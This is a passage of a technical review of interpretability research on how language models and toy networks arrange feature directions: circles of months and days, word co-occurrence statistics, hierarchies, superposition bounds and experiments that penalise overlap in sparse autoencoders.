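For example, the network hardly reconstructed the word "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input. On ordinary validation texts, the network explained more than half of the word's variance, because related words such as the band members' surnames contributed to its score. Among the texts that contained "Beatles", 81% gave a better reconstruction than the word alone. When the related words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false positive. The disadvantage is that the network reconstructs a word poorly in an unusual context.

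In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the learned directions for the 12 months formed a circle, as the months do in the data. January appears with February and December more often than with August, and the data's 12 month columns form a circle in calendar order when plotted along their two main directions. The learned directions for "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months those words tend to appear with, so "December" raised the score for "Christmas", but the contributions of all 12 months together almost cancelled. A linear decoder recovered 98% of the months' variance without a ReLU, although no two month directions were at right angles.

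Different groups of words lost their structure at different widths. The directions for the months became nearly perpendicular to one another in networks where the Roman numerals, which are rarer, still had an ordered arrangement. At a width of 800, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words well enough to meet the chosen standard, while another 4,073 words required a nonlinear decoder.

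Prieto and colleagues also found clusters and a circle of months in a two-layer transformer. Its task was to identify which words had already appeared in a text, so it is more like the bag-of-words network than like an ordinary language model. They do not yet have a full theory of when constructive interference dominates and when filtering does.

### Circles from word statistics

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle of months mathematically. They start with word embedding models such as word2vec, which learn only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j appear together, and Pᵢ the overall frequency of word i. The models approximately factorise the table

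Mᵢⱼ = log(Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ))

In a table of word co-occurrences, the entry for two words is positive if they appear together more often than they would by chance. Each large eigenvalue λ of this table gives one coordinate of each word's embedding, equal to √λ times that word's entry in the corresponding eigenvector.

For the months, Mᵢⱼ depends almost entirely on the time between month i and month j. Multiplying such a table by a wave that completes one cycle per year, cos(2πj/12), replaces each value of the wave with a weighted sum of all its values, where each weight depends only on how far apart the two months are. The result is the same wave multiplied by a constant, so the wave is an eigenvector. The sine wave with the same period has the same eigenvalue, and plotting one wave against the other places the months on a circle.

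Waves with two or more cycles per year are also eigenvectors, and they add ripples to the circle in further dimensions. These waves have smaller amplitudes because co-occurrence changes smoothly with time. For example, if co-occurrence decays exponentially over about half a year, the paper's formula gives the second wave 52% of the first one's amplitude. A sequence with two ends, such as the years of history, produces an open curve with similar ripples. Karkada and colleagues found that these predictions agreed well with word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and with the internal activations of large language models, although the proofs cover only the embedding models.

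The circle does not depend on how often months appear with one another. Karkada and colleagues deleted every entry for a pair of months from a table of 25,000 words, and embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle in the right order. (They left out May, which is also a common verb.) The order of the months can be recovered from the rest of the vocabulary because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Because so many words share this pattern, its eigenvalues are large, and changing those 144 entries hardly affects them.

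*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the derivation to other symmetries. In Bach's chorales, for instance, the statistics of chords stay roughly the same when all chords are transposed or inverted. This symmetry accounts for 82% of the structure in how chords occur together and predicts the shape of their embeddings.

### Presence-coding and value-coding features

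Some shapes appear even when the inputs are uncorrelated. For example, small networks trained on modular addition arrange numbers in circles, although every pair of numbers is equally common in the data. To explain these cases, Prieto and colleagues distinguish two kinds of feature.

A presence-coding feature represents whether something, such as the word "cat", is present. A linear classifier can detect it, and the task does not require any particular angle between its direction and those of other features. Any shape such features form comes from correlations in the data and from a lack of space.

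A value-coding feature represents a number, such as a latitude or the cosine of an angle, that a linear function can read from the activations. Two such features form a coordinate system. If a network represents the latitude and longitude of cities, plotting the cities by these two values produces a map. The map needs no superposition because its points are many inputs plotted along two directions, rather than many feature directions packed into a small space.

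Prieto and colleagues trained one network to add numbers modulo 113 (keeping only the remainder after division by 113) and another to predict which of eight compass directions one US city lies in from another. No pair of inputs appeared twice. In the second network, linear probes explained 98% of the variance in the coordinates of cities not used to fit the probes. Prieto and colleagues then removed parts of the embeddings to see which ones the networks used.

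| Part of the embedding kept | Accuracy, compass directions | Accuracy, modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 97.9% | 100% |
| Value-coding directions only | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Everything else | 22.4% | 3.1% |

The value-coding directions made up less than a tenth of the dimensions, but these two small networks relied almost entirely on them. The shape is therefore part of the networks' computation.

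Value-coding features fit poorly with the idea that a feature grows stronger as its vector gets longer. Doubling the vector for a cosine of 0.4 gives a cosine of 0.8, which represents a different angle, not a stronger version of the same one. Doubling the vector for 0.6 gives 1.2, which is invalid because a cosine can't exceed 1.

### Do language models use their circles?

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, by Joshua Engels and colleagues, gives the best-known evidence of circles in language models. They grouped strongly overlapping vectors from an SAE dictionary, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and looked for shapes in the result. In GPT-2 small, they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century.

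*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* also proposes a test of whether such a shape is one feature or several. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two statistically independent parts, such as latitude and longitude. It is also reducible if the parts are never active together, such as separate directions for different breeds of dog. The circles of days and months scored among the least reducible of 1,000 groups. The paper therefore replaces single feature directions with small subspaces that are nearly perpendicular to one another. Packing theory could still apply to the subspaces, but not to the positions within each one.

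Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions about days correctly, and 125 of 144 about months. The researchers then moved the representation of the starting day or month to another point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole layer did, so the plane contains most of the information the model uses to identify the day or month. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 of the day questions and 10 of the month questions correctly, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

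A model can use positions on a circle without doing arithmetic by moving around it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B works out which month comes six months after August. The model represents months in a circle, but it first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The directions it uses for the sum have periods of 2, 5 or 10, which suit decimal addition, rather than 12.

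It is also doubtful whether the spaces between the days mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lay slightly closer to Sunday, and "very late on Monday" closer to Tuesday, which suggested a continuous scale of time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in three models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days and moved an early layer's activations along it at constant speed. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between, as if there were seven separate states.

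Time of day shifted the activations around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather shifted them by similar amounts. Moving the activations halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while moving them the same distance along a direction outside the curve changed it by one to two hours.

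For sentences that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations stayed near one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle as the day became less certain, so they did not fill the gaps between days either.

Earlier work by Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues found that output changed smoothly along the same kind of curve. Gupta and colleagues attribute the smoothness to moving the activations in a late layer, where changes pass almost directly into the output. They acknowledge that part of their own stepwise pattern comes from the output scores for the names of the days, and that researchers do not fully understand why models are less sensitive to changes in some regions. They also note that days are discrete, so the result may not carry over to quantities such as temperature.

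### Hierarchies and curves

Hierarchies produce another kind of regular overlap. In 2025, Kiho Park and colleagues proposed that language models represent levels of a hierarchy with perpendicular components. For example, if "animal" is (1, 0, 0), "dog" could be (1, 1, 0) and "cat" (1, 0, 1). The component that distinguishes dogs from other animals is then perpendicular to the animal component. But "dog" and "cat" overlap, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, because they share the animal component, even if there is plenty of room to move them apart.

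*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives a similar structure from word statistics, using categories from the lexical database WordNet. The largest differences in co-occurrence separate broad categories and smaller ones separate narrower categories, so successive principal directions divide the hierarchy from coarse to fine. Principal directions are always perpendicular, which helps explain why the components of the hierarchy are nearly perpendicular. The same structure appears in large language models, but this agreement concerns only positions, and testing whether models use these right angles requires an intervention.

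For some continuous quantities, there is more evidence that the model uses the shape. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) examines how a language model places line breaks in text. The model represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position on a rippled curve, and many attention heads together build this curve. Although the count is a single number, the curve bends through several dimensions. The bending lengthens the curve without lengthening its vectors, so neighbouring counts can lie farther apart. Interventions and tests with character sequences designed to disrupt the count support this account.

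*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that when researchers moved activations for colours and temperatures gradually from one typical value to another, the model's answers changed smoothly and predictably, so positions along the path affect behaviour. However, the experiments with days show that researchers also need to check that the intermediate activations occur in ordinary text and that the result does not depend on intervening close to the output. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds that a language model's numerical estimates lie on curved surfaces, and concludes that effective control has to follow the curvature instead of adding a fixed direction. The evidence so far is limited to numbers.

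### Does superposition explain where features lie?

Some interpretability researchers have argued that the positions of feature directions contain information that superposition does not explain. Suppose someone describes an activation space by listing every feature, its meaning and how strongly it is active on each input, but describes the directions only as an arbitrary set with small overlaps. A new activation space built from this description would contain the same features, active on the same inputs, but the days of the week would no longer lie in order on a circle. If later layers depend on that order, they could not use the new space. Adding the full list of directions to the description would restore the order but would not explain why the directions are where they are.

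The directions for the seven days of the week might lie close together for many reasons, but an arbitrary arrangement would be unlikely to put them in calendar order. Maps of SAE dictionaries also contain groups of related vectors, such as the clusters in the vision model DINOv2. This evidence contradicts the idea that only the total interference on a feature matters, regardless of which other features cause it.

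Prieto and colleagues reply that these positions can result from compressing correlated features. Their bag-of-words network has one direction per word and only has to reconstruct its input, yet it produces clusters and an ordered circle. On this view, superposition is still correct, but it is wrong to assume that features are independent. A description of the activation space would need to include how often features occur together, the network's width and the penalty on its weights.

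Explaining the positions by the overlaps between directions would be circular, since a full table of overlaps already determines the arrangement up to a rotation. Correlations in the data avoid this problem because researchers can measure them without looking at the network. Karkada and colleagues take this approach furthest, predicting the shape of the curves as well as the order of the points.

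Correlations can explain the clusters, the order of the months and probably much of the hierarchical structure. They also explain why a model can have a circle that it does not use for arithmetic. But they cannot explain the circles in networks trained on modular addition, where all pairs of numbers are equally common. Those circles exist because the computation requires them. The curve for counting characters may be another such case, but both explanations could apply to the same shape, since a model could acquire an arrangement from word statistics and then learn to use it.

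Changing the training data is one way to separate the explanations. If correlations produce the circle of months, the circle should not appear in a model trained on text without seasonal patterns. Removing only the sentences that mention two months would not be enough, because other seasonal words preserve the order. Interventions can test whether a model computes with a shape. If it does, moving an activation along the shape in an early layer should change later results as a change in the represented quantity would.

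Widening the network is another way to test why a shape forms. A shape that comes from compression should fade as the network becomes wide enough to give each feature its own direction, as the circle of months did in the 12-feature network, but a shape that the computation requires should remain.

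## What wider spacing does for reading features back

The differences between learned, random and ideal arrangements matter to a network only if they change how well later layers can read the features. This section uses the example of 65,536 features in 4,096 dimensions. The ideal arrangement is an equiangular tight frame (ETF), in which every absolute overlap equals the Welch limit, 0.0151. No real-valued ETF of this size exists, because the reciprocal of the overlap would have to be an odd whole number and here it is 66.1, but 0.0151 still serves as a best case. For random directions, the largest absolute overlap is about 0.10.

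### Guarantees for every set of active features

Suppose at most k features are active, with strengths between −1 and 1, and the network reads each feature along its own direction. Every other active feature changes the readout by at most the coherence μ, so the interference is at most kμ. All errors therefore stay within a tolerance ε if kμ ≤ ε. But μ is at least about 1/√d when n is much larger than d, so this bound guarantees that for at most about ε√d active features, however well the directions are packed.

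If features are either present (1) or absent (0), a threshold only has to separate the two cases. The readout is at most kμ for an absent feature and at least 1 − (k − 1)μ for a present one, so a threshold can separate them if (2k − 1)μ < 1. In the example, this condition guarantees recovery of any 33 active features for the ideal arrangement and any 5 for random directions.

The figure for random directions is too pessimistic because it is calculated as if every overlap were as large as the largest of 2.1 billion. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an exact criterion for the toy model's reader, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), which succeeds if its output is positive for exactly the features that are present. For unit vectors, some bias works for every set of up to k features if and only if, for each feature, the k largest positive overlaps and the absolute values of the k − 1 most negative overlaps sum to less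 than 1. The positive overlaps add up to the most that other features can raise the feature's readout when it is absent, and the negative ones to the most that they can lower it when it is present.

For a typical random direction in the example, a normal approximation puts this sum at about 0.81 for k = 7 and 1.03 for k = 9. Random directions can handle any set of about 7 features, even for the worst of the 65,536. Ivanitskiy and colleagues' general theorem for Gaussian random directions gives a range for k of order √(d/log n) to √d. With the theorem's constants, this narrows k only to between 3 and 215 here.

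For an ETF with more than d + 1 vectors, they prove that the limit is 1/μ, rounded up, then halved and rounded down. That again gives 33. The limit is halved because nearly every vector in such a frame has many positive and many negative overlaps, so the worst case can occur in both directions. A simplex has only negative overlaps, so the halving does not apply, and any d of its d + 1 features can be active together.

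In the worst case, the ideal arrangement handles nearly five times as many active features as a random one, and this ratio grows only about as fast as √(log n). But the worst case is a poor guide to what training favours. Toy networks learn opposite pairs, which by the same criterion guarantee only k = 1, because two opposite features cancel. Yet ten features drawn at random from 4,096 such pairs include both members of a pair only about 0.5% of the time.

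### Typical sets

In a typical set of features, positive and negative overlaps mostly cancel. If k overlaps of size about 1/√d have random signs, they sum to roughly √(k/d), compared with k/√d if they all have the same sign. Interference therefore stays small until k is a sizeable fraction of d. That fraction shrinks as log n grows, because all n readouts must be right at once. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that for nearly tight frames with low coherence, the ReLU reader recovers almost every random set of up to order d/log n features.

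One of their examples is an ETF of 50 vectors in 25 dimensions, in which every pair has an absolute overlap of 1/7. The worst-case guarantee covers at most three active features, but for the six active features they plot, a threshold of 6/7 separates the active features from all the others.

The constants in the theorem matter a great deal at realistic sizes. For a tight frame of unit vectors and a failure probability δ, it requires the expected number of active features to satisfy

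k ≤ d · (1/(8 ln(2n/δ)) − μ/6)

With δ = 1%, the theorem guarantees about 21 features for the ideal arrangement in the example, fewer than the 33 that this arrangement can handle in every case. For random directions, μ/6 is larger than the first term, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

A direct estimate is more informative. For k active features with random directions in d dimensions, the interference is close to normal with standard deviation √(k/d). With a threshold of 1/2, all 65,536 readouts are correct with probability above 99% for up to about 39 active features. For the ideal arrangement, treating each overlap as 0.0151 with a random sign raises that limit to about 47.

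| Sets the reader must recover | Ideal arrangement | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Every set, using only the largest overlap | 33 | 5 |
| Every set, using the exact criterion | 33 | about 7 |
| 99% of random sets (estimate) | about 47 | about 39 |

The ideal arrangement gains only about a fifth on typical inputs. The standard deviation of its interference is just 3% lower, and most of the gain comes from having no unusually large overlaps.

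Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, proves a related result for random directions. Fix a set of k active features, then draw the directions at random. Without noise, every readout is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

The width is now proportional to k. For ε = 1/2 and δ = 1%, 4,096 dimensions are enough for 31 active features. Vompa also simulated networks with 64 to 512 dimensions and up to 24 active features, and found that a normal approximation matched the failure rate closely when failures were rare.

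This probability is over the draw of the directions, so a particular set may still fail on some combinations of features. If those combinations are common in real inputs, the guarantee doesn't help. The tolerance also has to be small enough to detect the weakest active feature. If active strengths range from 0.2 to 1, a threshold needs ε of about 0.1 instead of 0.5. Keeping the same guarantee then requires 25 times the width. At the original width, the guarantee in the example drops from 31 active features to one. Noise uses up part of the same tolerance.

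### Choosing better linear probes

Reading a feature along its own direction is not always best, as the "cat" and "happy" example showed. Garg and colleagues therefore allow any set of directions and any set of linear probes. For a fixed tolerance ε, they prove that reading every combination of up to k features requires a width of at least order

(k²/log k) · log(n/k)

provided n is large compared with k³. Random directions, each used as its own probe, already succeed at order k² log n. No arrangement can therefore improve on random directions by more than logarithmic factors in this setting.

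The proof of the lower bound uses the table of every probe's response to every feature, which has rank at most d. If d is too small, Alon's theorem on near-identity tables implies that any group of n/(4k + 1) features contains a pair in which one feature's probe responds to the other by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem on graphs then guarantees enough such pairs that some probe responds this strongly to at least 2k other features. At least k of those responses have the same sign, and when those k features are active together, the probe's error exceeds ε.

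Adding a bias and a ReLU does not change the lower bound. The output of an increasing function can separate inputs with a feature from those without it only if the linear score inside the function already separates them. In the example, the leverage limit of Borobia and colleagues means that no arrangement lets linear probes with thresholds handle every set of 68 features.

Features can be read linearly even when their directions are close together, as in the earlier example of vectors in a narrow cone. In a construction by Garg and colleagues, the feature directions share one large component and the probes share another, so the directions are nearly parallel to one another, and so are the probes.

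Linear reading can work when features overlap heavily, but it requires longer vectors. For two directions to overlap by 0.9, the component they share must be three times as long as the rest of each vector. Garg and colleagues prove that when feature vectors and probes have lengths close to 1 and the tolerance is small, different features must be nearly perpendicular and each probe must point in nearly the same direction as its feature. A penalty on large weights could therefore favour wide spacing even where linear reading alone does not require it.

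### Sparse optimisation and sums of directions

A nonlinear decoder can use the fact that few features are active. One such decoder is basis pursuit, a method from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Among all lists of feature values x that satisfy Wx = h, basis pursuit chooses the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. With suitable directions, it exactly recovers every combination of up to k active features at a width of order k log(n/k), which grows nearly linearly with k instead of nearly quadratically.

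The standard sufficient condition, restricted isometry, requires the length of Wx, a weighted sum of feature directions, to be close to the length of x for every x with at most 2k nonzero values. The limit is 2k because two inputs with k active features each can differ in 2k places. If W mapped their difference to zero, both inputs would produce the same activation vector and no decoder could tell them apart. This is also why the triangle fails when all three of its features can be active.

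Coherence can establish this condition only for small k. It guarantees that the squared length of Wx is at least 1 − (2k − 1)μ times that of x, but this bound is positive only when k is below about √d/2. With 256 nonzero values in the example, the bound is −2.9 even for the ideal arrangement, which is uninformative because a squared length is never negative. For 256 typical random directions, cancellation keeps the squared length between about 0.56 and 1.56 times that of x. Extending such a bound to every possible set of directions adds the factor log(n/k).

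Good pairwise spacing can even go together with bad sums. Take the four coordinate axes in four dimensions and the four rows of a Hadamard matrix, scaled to unit length. No two of these eight vectors have an absolute overlap above 1/2, but

(1, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 0) = ½(1, 1, 1, 1) + ½(1, 1, −1, −1)

Two active features therefore produce exactly the same activations as two others. The same happens in 4,096 dimensions with the 8,192 vectors described earlier, whose overlaps never exceed 1/64. With the standard Hadamard matrix, some sets of 64 axes have the same sum as some sets of 64 rows. Random directions overlap more, but they produce no such exact coincidences, because any 4,096 of them are linearly independent with probability 1. A decoder of this type can therefore do better with random directions than with an arrangement whose coherence is nearly optimal.

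The constant in front of k log(n/k) also limits what one can conclude from the compressed-sensing width. In the example, 4,096 dimensions would be enough for about 400 active features if the constant were 2, but only about 60 if it were 10, which is below the ceiling for linear probes.

It is also unclear how much trained networks use such decoders. Basis pursuit solves an optimisation problem for each input, while a single layer applies a fixed linear map and a simple nonlinearity. Vompa argues that transformers could carry out an iterative version over several layers, which would let them use features packed too densely for an ordinary SAE's one-step encoder. His alternative encoder repeatedly compares its reconstruction with the activations, uses the difference to correct its estimates, and keeps only the largest ones. His argument does not show that transformers learn such a computation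 during training.

### What the theorems assume

All these results assume the feature directions are known, and most treat the set of active features as arbitrary or random. Shi and colleagues stress that finding unknown directions from activations is a separate problem that requires further assumptions. An SAE has to learn the directions and infer which features are active, so it may fail to recover a feature because its dictionary is wrong, even when the network's own directions are well spaced.

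Real features also occur together in regular patterns, which changes the effect of an overlap. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, propose a measure called effective interference, which combines the overlaps with statistics on how features are used. It separates helpful from harmful interference, and frequent weak interactions from rare strong ones. In their experiments, SAEs with constrained architectures selectively reduced overlap among features that were active together. Biases, adjustable gains and separate encoders let some helpful contributions remain. Averaging overlap over all pairs of vectors would largely hide this change.

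### Changing the spacing in a trained model

Experiments that alter the spacing avoid some of these assumptions. Coupled Adam, described earlier, altered the spacing of token vectors.

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, changed the spacing of feature directions. They took an SAE with 65,536 dictionary vectors for Gemma 2 2B, a language model with 2,304 dimensions, and trained it further on mathematical problems, adding a penalty on squared overlaps between the vectors. They then fixed the dictionary, inserted the SAE halfway through the model, and fine-tuned the model around it. The later layers received only the SAE's output, which used 20 vectors at a time. They compared three penalty strengths with no penalty.

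Stronger penalties reduced the overlaps but did not significantly change accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They also did not significantly change interpretability, measured by how often another language model matched a written description of a feature to the right one of five text snippets. It succeeded in 37–47% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing.

Wider spacing did help when the researchers edited features. They found 12 dictionary vectors for first names and, in 30 problems, switched off one name's vector and switched on another's. Over 3,960 such edits, the new name appeared in the answer 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty and 62.2% without one. Accuracy on the edited problems stayed about the same.

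Results on two other measures were less consistent. The table shows how much of the original wording an edit preserved and how much it changed the pattern of active SAE features. Ideally, an edit would preserve the wording and change few other features.

| Penalty | Wording preserved | Change in active features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| Weak | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| Medium | 0.730 | 0.235 |
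| Strong | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The strongest penalty gave the best result on both measures, but the weaker penalties did worse than no penalty. If smaller overlaps were the only cause, we would expect results to improve steadily as the penalty increased.

Miller and colleagues support the experiment with a theorem that bounds the side effects of an edit in terms of the mean squared overlap. In a simulation with 12 features in 8 dimensions, edits had smaller side effects when the dictionary had less overlap. An ideal arrangement of that size has just over a third of the mean squared overlap of random directions, but at the size of the Gemma dictionary, the ideal is only 3.5% below random. The penalty therefore probably helped there by removing overlap above the random level, perhaps between related vectors such as those for names, rather than by approaching an optimal packing.

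The edits were also an easy test for side effects, because changing a name does not change the arithmetic. Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis have proposed that superposition causes adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a network fail. Miller and colleagues did not measure robustness, but they suggest testing whether more nearly perpendicular features would make a model less vulnerable to these inputs.
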